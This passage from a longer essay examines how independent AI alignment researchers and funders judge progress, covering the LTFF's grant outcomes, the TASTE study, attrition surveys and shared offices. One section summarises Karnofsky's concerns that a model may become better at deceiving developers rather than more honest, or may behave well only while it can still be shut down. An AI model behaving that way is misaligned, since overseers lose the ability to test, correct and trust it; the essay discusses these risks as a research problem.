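| Remote mentor | None | Week 4, if the researcher describes the prompts |
| Forum post | A few days' writing | Week 5 or 6, if an expert reads it closely |
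| Direct request for comments | One message | Around week 7, if the person replies |
| Conference | Writing a paper | Around week 21, if a reviewer asks |
| Alignment Journal | Paper and preprint | Probably never, because the editors would decline it without review |
| Application for renewal | One day | Probably never, since managers mostly judge the plan |
| Coach | $3,900 over six months | Never |

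If the researcher builds every later experiment on the 94% figure, finding the mistake in week 21 instead of week 3 wastes 18 of the grant's 26 weeks. Before then, the researcher may have received encouraging comments and even a new grant because of the figure.

Nearly everyone who relies on the write-up, including an AI model, will miss the mistake. Giving the model the code and data exposes the rewording, and the researcher can do this after every experiment, even when nothing seems wrong. It helps to ask the model specifically how the test could be easier than it looks.

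Once the researcher has the corrected figure of 60%, they must decide whether to spend the remaining five months improving it or drop the project. An AI model will give an opinion on that too, but in the TASTE study even the best model agreed with experts less often than other people did when judging which of two safety proposals was better.

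## How can a researcher or a funder tell whether the work is succeeding?

A researcher whose lie detector is right 60% of the time can see that it works badly, but a better result is harder to interpret. If the detector later reaches 90% on questions it has never seen, and the test is sound, it is still unclear whether this makes any future AI system safer. The researcher has to form a view on that before working on the detector for another six months, and so does the funder deciding whether to renew the grant.

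### Why a good result can mislead

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, wished that AI safety research worked like car safety research. A manufacturer can crash a test car and get a fairly good idea of what would happen on the road. If it misses a fault, the usual result is a few accidents and a recall. Karnofsky gave four reasons why developers might learn much less from a good test result on an AI system.

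One problem in measuring AI safety is named after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while hiding his drug use. If developers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving them less often, the model may have become more honest, but it may also have become better at deceiving them or at judging when they would catch it.

Success is also hard to judge because an AI system might behave well while people can still modify it or shut it down, and differently once they can't. In *King Lear*, the elder daughters flatter their father until he gives up his throne, then turn on him. Developers can't reliably test whether a system would change in this way, because a fully realistic test would require them to give up control of it.

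Karnofsky also compared the field to medicine that can experiment only on mice. The systems of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their supervisors in the way he feared, so researchers had to study something simpler. That problem has eased, because researchers now build "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' study could also work on deception in small open models. But small models may still be a poor guide to the systems people worry about most. Karnofsky's last reason was that systems far more capable than humans might reason in ways we can't follow, so a method that worked on earlier systems could fail without anyone noticing.

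The lie detector's 90% accuracy was measured on one current model, which had no reason to hide anything from it. The researcher could repeat the test on several models of increasing ability and see whether accuracy falls. That would be better evidence, though it would still involve a guess about models nobody has built.

Researchers at large companies face the same difficulty, but their managers share the decision to continue and take some of the blame if the project leads nowhere. On a small grant, the recipient and one fund manager have to make that decision, and the recipient's income depends on it.

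### Results with a score and results without one

Some alignment work is much easier to judge than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric improved. In "normal science", they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, or whether the mathematics is correct. In "conceptual research", they can't rely mainly on experiments or proofs and have to judge by thinking, as in philosophy or in forecasting the distant future. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker record of agreeing on conceptual questions.

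Small grants have paid for all of these. Joseph Bloom's search for circuits in a trained model was normal science, since someone else could run his code and see whether the components did what he described. Wentworth's work on natural latents is a mixture, because a mathematician can confirm that his theorems follow from the two conditions, but proofs can't establish that people's concepts are natural latents or that knowing this would help align an AI system. Nor could a proof settle the objection from the reader who thought the theory lumped different things together.

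frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, lists safety problems that anyone can score, such as making a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its safeguards. It is harder to put a number on whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. People also have to decide which numbers are worth raising. But frmsaul wants the field to build more benchmarks and take them more seriously, on the principle that people can't improve what they can't measure.

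Scores also protect against a judge's mistakes. In its account of the agents that reduced failures in small models, Anthropic points out that an objective benchmark measured whether a fix worked, while on harder tasks human judges could miss an agent's errors. Someone still has to check that the fix holds in situations unlike the test and that the model hasn't lost general ability.

A score also appeals to somebody working alone because it doesn't depend on anyone's approval and a funder can read it at a glance. The danger is that small, tangible results can keep winning grants whether or not they matter, as Bob's did in Wentworth's story. A researcher can guard against this by writing down, before the experiments start, why a better score would matter and what would show that it doesn't.

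### How far experts agree

Researchers and funders have no score to measure success by, so they have to rely on expert opinion. In a conversation, Wentworth guessed that he and Hubinger would rank grant applications very differently but mostly agree on which deserved any money. Neither of them tested this, and Wentworth, unlike Hubinger, generally didn't assess applications.

Wentworth reasons that funders with enough money could back any plausible view. This helps them choose whom to fund but hardly helps them judge results, because a year later the view is usually still plausible and the work is still valuable if the view is right. A theorist could meet both conditions at every renewal without getting any closer to a solution.

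Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how often experts agree when judging AI safety proposals, so that they could test whether AI models can judge them too. A Claude model worked out what questions might have prompted 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to fellows at Anthropic, and Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in all. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with one of the others.

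Two researchers scoring alone agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which the rater reported strong confidence. It reached 83% when the rater had also scored the proposals at least two points apart, but only about 18 pairs met that condition.

These results fit Wentworth's guess fairly well. People disagreed about how to rank similar proposals and agreed much more about large differences. But the study doesn't test the guess directly, because nobody in it had to say which proposals deserved money.

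Experts can also agree and be wrong. Suppose that one of two proposals is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability *p*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If experts do better than chance, agreement of 53% implies that *p* is about 0.62, and agreement of 68% implies 0.8. At 53% agreement, a researcher who asks one expert to choose between two projects would get the better one about 62% of the time. Asking five experts separately and following the majority would raise this to about 72%. Both figures are too optimistic if experts share blind spots, because they would then agree on wrong answers more often.

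Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort the disagreements by cause. More time or clearer writing might have removed the cause of about 37% of them. In these cases, one rater had misread the proposal (17%) or didn't know about earlier work (9%), both found the text confusing (6%), or it was unclear how closely a proposal had to answer its question (5%). Another 44% were differences of substance, in which raters had different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AIs would behave (23%), or gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of making progress (21%).

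Independent researchers can ask a friend to check their plan for passages that are easy to misread. If two experts disagree about whether a technique will work on a different kind of model, the researcher may be able to test it on such a model, which would be more informative than a third opinion.

Raters in *TASTE* had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal. One reader doubted that this was enough for a considered view. A supervisor who sees the work every week for a year should judge it better, but a quick reply to a message asking for an opinion is much like the raters' judgments.

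For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident rater had seen a clear difference. They estimated that other experts would choose the same proposal as the rater 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, and scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting.

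Part of the gap arose because the models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed models' estimates of which was better by up to 25 percentage points. Anyone who asks a model to choose between two projects should therefore ask in both orders.

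With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could do as well as people.

An experiment with a score requires less judgement, because the score shows which idea worked. A lone researcher could reasonably use a model to search for ways to improve the score, but should give its output little weight when deciding whether to continue the project for another six months.

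### What became of the LTFF's early grants

Funders can also wait and see what their grants produce. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried this for the LTFF in 2021, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He looked at the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. For each grant, he briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, then judged whether the grant had achieved the purpose in the fund's published reasons, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. He contacted few people, because he wanted most of the value of a full evaluation in a fifth of the time. He also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

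| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 14% |
| Unclear, for lack of public evidence | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 | 100% |

By this count, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations. If every unclear grant also succeeded, the figure would be 17 of 23 (74%). Weighted by grant size, the range is 41% to 76%.

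Sempere's text gives "a 30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than any rate in his table, and he doesn't show how he got it. Including the five excluded grants in the total, with none counted as a success, gives a rate of 39% by number of grants and 33% by money. Both figures fall within his range, but that may be a coincidence.

The result depends heavily on the six unclear grants, which averaged about $48,000, compared with about $30,000 for the eleven successes. Sempere first leaned towards treating silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found that a few people had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. Excluding the unclear grants gives a success rate of 65%, which is right only if they went about as well as the others.

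Comparing results with expectations is also an awkward way to measure success. Someone with a modest plan can easily exceed expectations, while an ambitious theorist who makes real progress may fall short of them. In the table, six grants did better than expected, five did as expected and six did worse, and one reader reasonably concluded that the fund had judged its grantees' chances about right. But a funder can predict results accurately and still spend its money on things of little value.

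Sempere's sample also doesn't measure independent research. He publicly described only two of his assessments, and neither grant paid for research. One grant gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment. Miles's average views per video had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere estimated the cost at between 7 and 30 cents a view. He rated the grant more successful than expected, but said its real value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which was difficult to measure.

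The other was $50,000 to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. According to Matyuhin, the grant kept the centre open until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved its events online. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected. Together the two grants account for 11% of the money he assessed. Other grants in his table paid for conferences and workshops, and only one was for upskilling. The table is therefore a poor guide to the hundreds of grants the fund made from 2022, many of them to people changing career.

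He did report that most individuals with a research direction had visible results, and that those without visible results seemed to have had vaguer plans. But he warned that he might be calling plans vague because they had failed, and he gave no separate count for researchers. He was more confident that people did much better when they had experience of the kind of work they proposed. Steven Byrnes, who blogged unpaid for a year before he applied, fits this pattern. A fund that selects for such experience will favour people who can afford to work unpaid first.

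### Why so few evaluations are public

Sempere was surprised that neither the LTFF nor any of its large donors had already done a similar review. He showed some of the fund's managers his full version, which assessed each grant, and some of them found it at least somewhat useful. He didn't publish it because people who had produced nothing might already feel bad, and he didn't want others to treat them poorly when most had probably taken a reasonable risk. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake could do disproportionate harm to the person concerned.

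Publishing assessments is a much bigger problem for grants to individuals than for grants to organisations, because it is hard to judge a one-person project without judging the person. One 2019 recipient offered to let Sempere publish their assessment. A fund could publish assessments only of people who agreed, but those whose grants had gone well would probably agree more often, making the published record look better than the real one. Some of the LTFF's later grantees declined even a public description of their grant, so an outsider can't repeat Sempere's search for those grants.

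Careful evaluation also takes time. Sempere avoided asking many people for help because it would have raised the cost significantly. In the discussion of his review, someone from EA Funds suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that readers rated highly enough, whatever its findings, because they didn't want a payment that might encourage reviewers to flatter the fund or make others think they had.

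In 2023 a donor asked the LTFF what share of people on upskilling grants were doing useful work in the field several years later. A manager replied that the fund had been making these grants in large numbers for only a year or two, but that its light checks suggested they often helped people move into useful work quickly. The fund was trying to arrange evaluations with outside groups, to reduce bias, and hoped to share figures within a few months. But by mid-2026 it had not published even an ordinary payout report for a long time. Sempere's table is probably still the fullest public account of how the LTFF's grants turned out.

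A fund could do better than this with little extra work. Sempere pointed out that grantees already sent reviews of their work to CEA, and that someone could use these for routine evaluations. If the fund published only the number of grants in each class, without names, it would spare individuals most of the embarrassment, and donors and applicants would still know far more than they do now.

### Can a low success rate be a good sign?

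Sempere found the 30 to 40% success rate disappointing, but thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk, which is the hits-based defence. Another reader thought so many successes suggested that the fund was being too cautious.

The success rate isn't enough to judge the work, because it ignores how large the successes were. The example below compares three imaginary sets of 20 grants, in which an ordinary success is worth 1 unit and a hit is worth 50.

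| Type of funder | Ordinary successes | Hits | Success rate | Expected value of 20 grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 0% | 80% | 16 |
| Risky, with hits fairly common | 30% | 5% | 35% | 56 |
| Risky, with hits rare | 30% | 1% | 31% | 16 |

The two risky funders have almost the same success rate, but one achieves three and a half times as much as the other. The worse one, whose hits are rare, does no better than the cautious funder. Twenty grants are too few to tell the risky funders apart, because the better one would have no hits 36% of the time and the worse one 82% of the time.

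Sempere thought that a run of failures should make a donor more optimistic only under odd assumptions. Every grant would have to be a huge success, a failure or a safe bet, and the safe bets would have to be worth much less than the average of the other two. If the value of grants varies more smoothly, a failure should make the donor less optimistic. Another reader wanted a separate class for grants that did extremely well, since one of them could be worth more than all the rest together. Sempere agreed that ignoring total value was one of the weaker parts of his review.

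The LTFF's whole history would be a much better test. Over 820 grants, a hit rate of 5% would produce about 41 hits and a rate of 1% about 8, a difference too large to be luck. But someone would have to identify the hits, which is feasible for a video channel or widely used software. It is much harder for a theory such as natural latents, which might justify hundreds of failed grants or lead nowhere. A funder who wants to defend grants for conceptual work in this way should write down, before paying, what would count as a hit and roughly when to look for it.

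## How many give up, and where do they go?

A funder can also ask whether its grantees still work on alignment a few years later. People in the field often assume that many give up, but nobody seems to have published the figures needed to test this. In the surveys that come closest, most respondents had stayed.

"Giving up" can also mean leaving alignment altogether or only leaving independent work. A researcher who goes back to ordinary software work has left the field, at least for a while, and only this is attrition. Those who take a safety job, start a doctorate or found an organisation are still working on alignment, and their funders often hoped for that outcome. Adam Shimi, for example, was looking for a post when the LTFF funded him.

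In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, Shimi worried about people who find no such job. He said initial funding was easy to get, but there was no plan for supporting people outside the labs in the long term. He also thought a year away could damage a person's previous career and make it harder to go back.

### Richard Möhn's four years

Richard Möhn, the software developer in Kagoshima, wrote the fullest public account of leaving. He published *I'm leaving AI alignment* on 12 March 2020, with a timeline of what he had done, and added to it over the next fourteen months.

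Möhn started in April 2016 as a research student at Kagoshima University. He experimented with interrupting AI systems that learn by trial and reward, and spent much of the year trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organisation. In 2017 he took part-time work to support himself and began writing a program that he hoped would persuade one organisation to hire him. In 2018 he applied to Ought, which didn't hire him, but he improved some of its code.

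With funding from Paul Christiano, he was able to leave the part-time job around the end of that year. He first built a program based on one of Christiano's ideas, in which people answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. From June 2019 he read about alignment, defined 23 possible research projects, chose one and ran experiments for it. He also studied the basics of machine learning for the third time. By early 2020 the money from Christiano had run out, two funds had rejected him, and he knew of no alignment organisation that would employ him remotely. For family reasons, he didn't want to move.

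His post opens with a diagram of what an independent researcher needs and how those needs depend on one another. Funding gives the researcher time to study and do research. Study builds the knowledge that research requires, and good results help bring in more funding. Relationships help too, because they lead to joint work, criticism, encouragement and sometimes access to computers, and because funders listen to people they know. But someone who lives far from other researchers needs time and money to meet them.

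These dependencies form loops, so a shortage of one thing soon causes a shortage of the others. Möhn had too little training to get strong results quickly, and too few contacts to make up for it. When the money stopped, he lost the time he needed to fix either problem. He thought more funding would have broken all the loops at once. That is plausible, but he was explaining his own rejection, and Christiano had already paid for nine months of work that didn't produce good enough results to win a renewal.

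Möhn blamed himself for much of what went wrong, and his view of the main mistake changed:

- **March 2020:** he had tried to produce results and get hired from the start. He should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning.
- **December 2020:** projects might have been fine after all, but he had jumped between areas and started from scratch each time. He might also have done better in programming language theory, which already interested him, than in machine learning, which had seemed more relevant.
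- **May 2021:** staying in one area would also have let him keep building relationships with the people in it.

Möhn also made smaller mistakes. He spent up to a week on each job application, missed the best conferences and summer schools, and didn't get his dawdling under control until the start of 2020, which he thought was too late. One reader pointed out that he could have worked as a machine learning engineer anywhere for a year or two and then moved into safety. Möhn agreed and couldn't remember why he had dismissed the idea.

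Asked what would have helped, Möhn described the mentor he wished he had had in early 2016. The mentor would have been patient with a "bungling young person", had time for a weekly video call, and decided how they should work together, because Möhn wouldn't have known. In a later comment he added that the mentor should have noticed his weak foundations and told him to study whatever he enjoyed for a year or two. He still didn't know how to find such a person.

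He also wanted to do something enjoyable after four years of doing what he thought he should. He could tell whether his software worked, but he always doubted that his research was useful. He took a software job that he considered valuable, though not in this field. He still coordinated applications for AI Safety Camp between October 2020 and January 2021, so he might not count as having left the field if volunteering is included along with paid work.

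Leaving isn't always permanent either, and a survey taken five years after someone gives up can miss their return. One person who replied to Möhn had decided around 2004 that they weren't suited to alignment research and became a software engineer. In 2017 they realised they had something to contribute after all, and by 2020 they were doing alignment research as an unpaid hobby.

### Grantees who stayed in the field

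Jay Bailey, an Australian software engineer, nearly ended up the same way. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, he describes joining MATS after a period of upskilling. He had applied to a wide range of mentors because he just wanted to get in. Once there, he spent a lot of time on mathematics, which was never going to be his strength, and got little done.

Bailey then tried interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, and applied to MATS again. The application included a two-week research sprint with a partner, who did most of the work in the first week and then suggested that they finish separately. Bailey gave up after a couple of days alone and concluded that he wasn't suited to this kind of research. By then he had accepted six months' funding for an interpretability project with Joseph Bloom.

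The two eventually made it work by having Bailey do the engineering tasks that Bloom kept putting off, so that Bloom could spend more time on research. Bailey explained this with an example from economics. Suppose Bloom does research five times as fast as Bailey but engineering only twice as fast. An hour of Bailey's engineering saves Bloom half an hour, in which Bloom does as much research as Bailey would in two and a half hours. So the project gains if Bailey does the engineering, even though he is slower at both jobs.

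At the end of that year he applied for jobs testing what AI models can do, and the British government's AI taskforce hired him. MATS now lists him at Arcadia Impact, and formerly at the AI Security Institute, the taskforce's successor. Before the taskforce hired him, he had been through an unproductive programme and a grant for work that didn't suit him, and someone checking halfway through the grant could easily have counted him as a failure.

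Bailey had also decided in advance that he would leave if he couldn't get a job in the field and twice failed to get funding. Möhn was in roughly that position when he left.

A rule like this prevents endless attempts, but it also removes people who were just unlucky. At the LTFF's acceptance rate of 37.4% for 2022 and early 2023, an applicant with average chances would fail twice in a row 39% of the time. This assumes the two decisions are independent, which they usually aren't, because the second fund often sees the same weaknesses.

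Marius Hobbhahn stopped working independently when he founded Apollo Research. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, he began doing safety research on the side in 2022 with an LTFF grant. He paused his doctorate, took part in MATS in early 2023, and concluded that nobody was testing models for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only to hide different aims. He thought this was the most important problem, so he started Apollo to test for it.

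John Wentworth, by contrast, was still working on natural abstraction at the end of 2025. In 2021 the LTFF gave him $35,000 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, and four of the fund's six managers gave his application the highest possible score (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021). Steven Byrnes is harder to classify, because he left self-employment for the Astera Institute without giving up much independence.

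People also move from organisations into independent work. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* describes one researcher's belief that MIRI's secrecy had deprived the research of useful feedback and slowed it down. The researcher hoped to publish more after leaving, although a future employer might prevent it.

These careers are weak evidence of how common each outcome is. Bailey, Hobbhahn, Wentworth and Byrnes are easy to trace because they stayed and kept publishing. People who leave usually have less reason to write about it, and Möhn is unusual in having written about it at length.

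### Who has counted?

The claim that most people quit has a weak basis. In a 2020 reply to Möhn's post, Linda Linsefors, who had just begun interviewing people trying to enter the field, made what she called a wild guess that many others were in the situation he had just left, and that most would quit after a few years without better support. In *What is the funding situation for AI Safety?*, she said she had no specific conclusions to share from the interviews. The interviews don't appear to have led to a published count.

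Surveys of people on mentored programmes suggest that most keep working on alignment. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78%.

Only 46% of alumni replied, which implies a total of about 157. The share still in alignment would be 36% if everyone who didn't reply had left, 90% if they had all stayed, and about 57% if they were half as likely to be in alignment as those who replied. The survey is therefore consistent with both high and very low attrition.

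Some respondents outside the 78% hadn't entirely left the field either. One was a postdoctoral researcher in another subject who still thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had been applying for safety jobs for years, had tried short-term grants and found them too stressful, and was starting to doubt that they would make much difference.

A follow-up of a smaller group is closer to the case of people on small grants. After the main MATS programme, fellows can apply for a four-month extension in which they work with less supervision. To join the one that ran from April to July 2024, they generally had to secure their own funding from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. MATS contacted these 36 people about five months after the extension ended, and 18 replied:

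| Status in December 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 | 33% |
| Doctorate | 4 | 22% |
| No job or funding found | 3 | 17% |
| Technical safety organisation | 1 | 6% |
| Building skills in industry, outside safety | 1 | 6% |
| Not stated in this breakdown | 3 | 17% |

11 were working full-time on AI safety and another 4 were doing some safety work. Those 15 are 83% of the people who replied, but only 42% of the 36 who took part. Five months is also too short to distinguish people who have left from those who are still looking.

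Independent researchers often did not plan to be independent. Nearly all of the 16 people who described their plans towards the end of the extension wanted to join an existing safety organisation, and most of those considering independent research worried about its stability. Yet a third of the people MATS later reached were independent, and MATS found no clear case of someone who had aimed to do safety work at a leading AI company and succeeded. Many probably stayed independent because they couldn't find a job.

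In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that organisations were extremely selective because too few senior researchers could supervise juniors, and that AI automation was raising the standard for new people. If so, fewer independent researchers will be able to move into jobs, and more will have to choose between another grant and leaving.

The largest dataset covers 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships, including MATS. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay found that around 80% were working in AI safety. He judged each case by eye, without a formal definition of safety work, and asked readers to treat the figure as a rough indication. He could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who had changed career might well remove it. The dataset also includes people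 who were still on a fellowship and had had little chance to leave.

Clay also found that 72 people, or 11%, had gone on to another fellowship. They had stayed in the field but hadn't necessarily found a lasting place in it. He said his data could also show what share were still in the field after one, two and three years, but he hadn't yet examined this.

A later MATS survey is even less useful for measuring attrition. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni replied, and MATS analysed 106 of them by cohort. Adding up the cohorts gives about 95% at AI safety organisations, but the accompanying text gives 50% to 80% or more. The cohort figures also show most respondents at leading AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with nearly all of them being at safety organisations. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. About 60% of the 106 came from the four most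 recent cohorts, which had the least time to leave.

Other surveys asked about different things. In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people who already worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had influenced them. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* looked at what stops people from becoming safety researchers. *Seeking participants for study of AI safety researchers* did invite former safety researchers, as well as current ones, to confidential interviews for a dissertation. Such interviews can explain why people left, but they can't show what share did, because the participants volunteered.

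The growth of the field doesn't show how many people leave either, because the same growth is possible with few departures or many. In the rough comparison of organisations earlier, technical safety staff grew from about 200 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. If nobody left, 400 people joined. If a fifth of the staff left each year and growth was steady, about 180 people left and 580 joined.

BlueDot Impact came closest to a proper count because it started with a complete list. For *2022 AI Alignment Course impact*, it used online profiles and an alumni survey to look up all 342 people it had accepted onto its 2022 course. It estimated that 18 were working on AI safety when they were accepted and that 123 (36%) were doing so roughly full-time in early 2024. Most of the other 219 had never worked in the field, so they can't all be counted as leavers. BlueDot measured how many people entered the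 field, but a funder could use the same method to measure how many grantees left.

### Comparison with doctoral students

A doctorate is the obvious comparison, since it is also a long period of modestly paid research that many people don't finish. Somewhat more than half of US doctoral students finish within ten years, though the rate varies widely by subject. Clay's 80% is much higher, but it measures something different.

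Retention figures cover different lengths of time. If 80% of grantees were still in the field after one year and people kept leaving at the same rate, 51% would remain after three years and 33% after five. Departures usually slow over time because the least suited people leave first, so the later figures would probably be higher. Even so, the field could keep most grantees for a year and lose more than half within a decade.

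Doctoral programmes and the alignment field also define success differently. A student who finishes a doctorate and then goes to work in finance counts as having completed it, but a grantee who makes the same move has left alignment. Conversely, if Hobbhahn never returns to his doctorate, his university will record him as not finishing, even though he started an alignment organisation.

Even a fair comparison with doctoral students couldn't show that working alone makes people leave, because doctoral students usually have several years of funding as well as a supervisor. If grantees left more often, short grants might be the reason. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare unsupervised researchers who had long funding with those who had short funding.

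### The count that would settle it

A useful count would take everyone who received a first grant for at least three months of alignment study or research during a fixed period, and record what each person was doing one, three and five years later. The LTFF's grants from January 2022 to April 2023 would be a good starting group, with more than forty such grants by the rough tally given earlier. All the recipients passed the three-year mark by April 2026, and the first will reach five years in January 2027.

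The figures below are invented, to show how the calculation would work for 40 people.

| Main activity | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent alignment research | 15 | 7 | 5 |
| Alignment job, degree or new organisation | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| Looking for alignment work or funding | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Work outside alignment | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Unknown | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| **Attrition, lowest to highest** | **13–23%** | **20–38%** | **25–48%** |

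The lower attrition figure counts only the people known to have left, and the higher one adds everyone whose status is unknown. After three years in this example, only 7 of the 40 are known to be independent, but at most 15 have left alignment. Counting only those still independent as retained would therefore greatly overstate the loss.

The count should include each person once, however many grants they received. It should separate people who are between grants from those who have left, or the result will depend heavily on the month of the count. Upskilling grants need their own total, because a person who studies for six months and decides that the work isn't for them may have used the money well.

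Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives no figures on what became of the fund's grantees. Only the fund and CEA have the full list, and the people who left may be the hardest for anyone else to find online. CEA could still check the whole list and publish the totals. This wouldn't take much work, since BlueDot traced 342 people and Clay went through more than 600 profiles by hand.

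To find out whether grants keep people in the field, CEA would also have to follow the applicants whom the LTFF narrowly rejected. A count of the LTFF's grantees would leave out Möhn, because the fund turned him down.

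## Do shared offices help?

Richard Möhn had few contacts partly because he lived far from other alignment researchers. Several organisations now run offices where independent researchers can get a desk among others in the field.

A desk in one of these offices provides company and a reason to keep regular hours, which made a big difference to the researcher on the two-month trial. It also makes quick help and criticism easier to get. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues note in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* that in an ordinary rented office it is hard to find someone to help install a software package or spend ten minutes criticizing a new idea. A researcher may also meet a future collaborator, employer or funder over lunch.

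A shared office can help researchers catch mistakes. If the researcher with the faulty lie detector had worked in one, an officemate might have asked how they wrote the prompts and found the mistake the same week. Officemates can also vouch for someone after a few months, though they may know more about the person's manner than about their results. But an office doesn't replace a supervisor, because nobody there has to ask about the work, read the code, or say that a project isn't worth another six months.

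Some offices provide a little supervision. The hotel in Blackpool described below grants short first stays and asks for evidence of progress before extending them. LISA planned fellowships in which researchers would meet its research director every two weeks and submit a progress report every three months. Most offices don't employ anyone to do this work.

### The main offices

The Lightcone Offices in Berkeley, California, were the largest early attempt. Lightcone, which Oliver Habryka runs, invited people whose work its team respected and people in good standing with the effective altruism movement, for example because they had a major funder. It kept out people who had broken important norms, such as by lying, and people it thought others would find very off-putting.

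Lightcone's offices cost about $70,000 a month in rent, $35,000 in food and drink and $5,000 in contractors, plus around $75,000 a year in staff time. The total was about $116,000 a month, or $1,160 for each of the roughly 100 people with more or less permanent access. The team thought it paid about one and a half times the necessary rent so that it could leave at short notice. With cheaper rent, the monthly cost per person would have been about $930. In the EA Forum discussion *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a reader put the offices' operating costs at $3 million, apparently for 2022. That would be about $2,500 per person per month, though it may include costs missing from the monthly figures.

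FAR AI had its main office in Lightcone's shared office, and opened its own space in Berkeley the month Lightcone's closed. In *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, it said that it hoped to add one to three organisations and perhaps a handful of independent researchers, with priority for organisations. It now invites independent researchers to apply on its *Programs* page. Over 40 people worked in the space according to a job advertisement, *Co-working Space Manager*, up from about 30 in its first months.

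Constellation, also in Berkeley, gives continuing access to what it calls "select individuals and teams". Others can apply for its *Visiting Fellowship*, which lasts three to six months. Fellows must already work full-time on AI safety or something close to it, and normally come in at least three days a week. Constellation pays for their travel, housing and meals but gives no stipend, so the fellowship could go well with a small grant. Nobody can hold the fellowship for more than six months in any two years.

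Across the bay in San Francisco, Mox rents desks and private offices to people working on AI safety and other new technology.

LISA, in London, mainly admits people with a record of good safety research or a convincing reference. By early 2025 it had five full-time staff and hosted organisations such as Apollo Research, several training programmes, and people affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities. According to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, awarded LISA £640,000 over two years for the office, or about £26,700 a month. It also gave LISA £563,600 for general support.

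The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), formerly the EA Hotel, provides lodging as well as desks. It established itself in the field by taking people whom cautious funders pass over, such as career changers with few credentials and researchers with unconventional ideas. *How The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research would use additional funding* put CEEALAR's running costs at £12,500 a month for about 20 people, or £625 each. The listing *Grantee Residency* offers a first stay of six weeks, which residents can extend to up to a year.

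CEEALAR has come close to shutting more than once. It received an emergency grant when it had just over a month's money left, and another donor then funded it for a full year (CEEALAR, 2024). In November 2025 it had about four months' money, lacked around 90% of its 2026 budget and needed £30,000 to repair a roof that was at risk of collapse. Colbourn's appeal on Manifund, *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof*, had raised $3,226 of its $150,000 goal.

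The cheapest office is in Belgrade. According to Belgrade AI Safety's *AI Safety Serbia Hub*, the whole space costs about €550 a month with utilities, because the landlords sympathise with the project. It has room for 10 to 15 people, though only about six have worked there comfortably at once. The project, then called AI Safety Hub Serbia, gave priority to citizens of countries such as Russia and China, who can enter Serbia without a visa.

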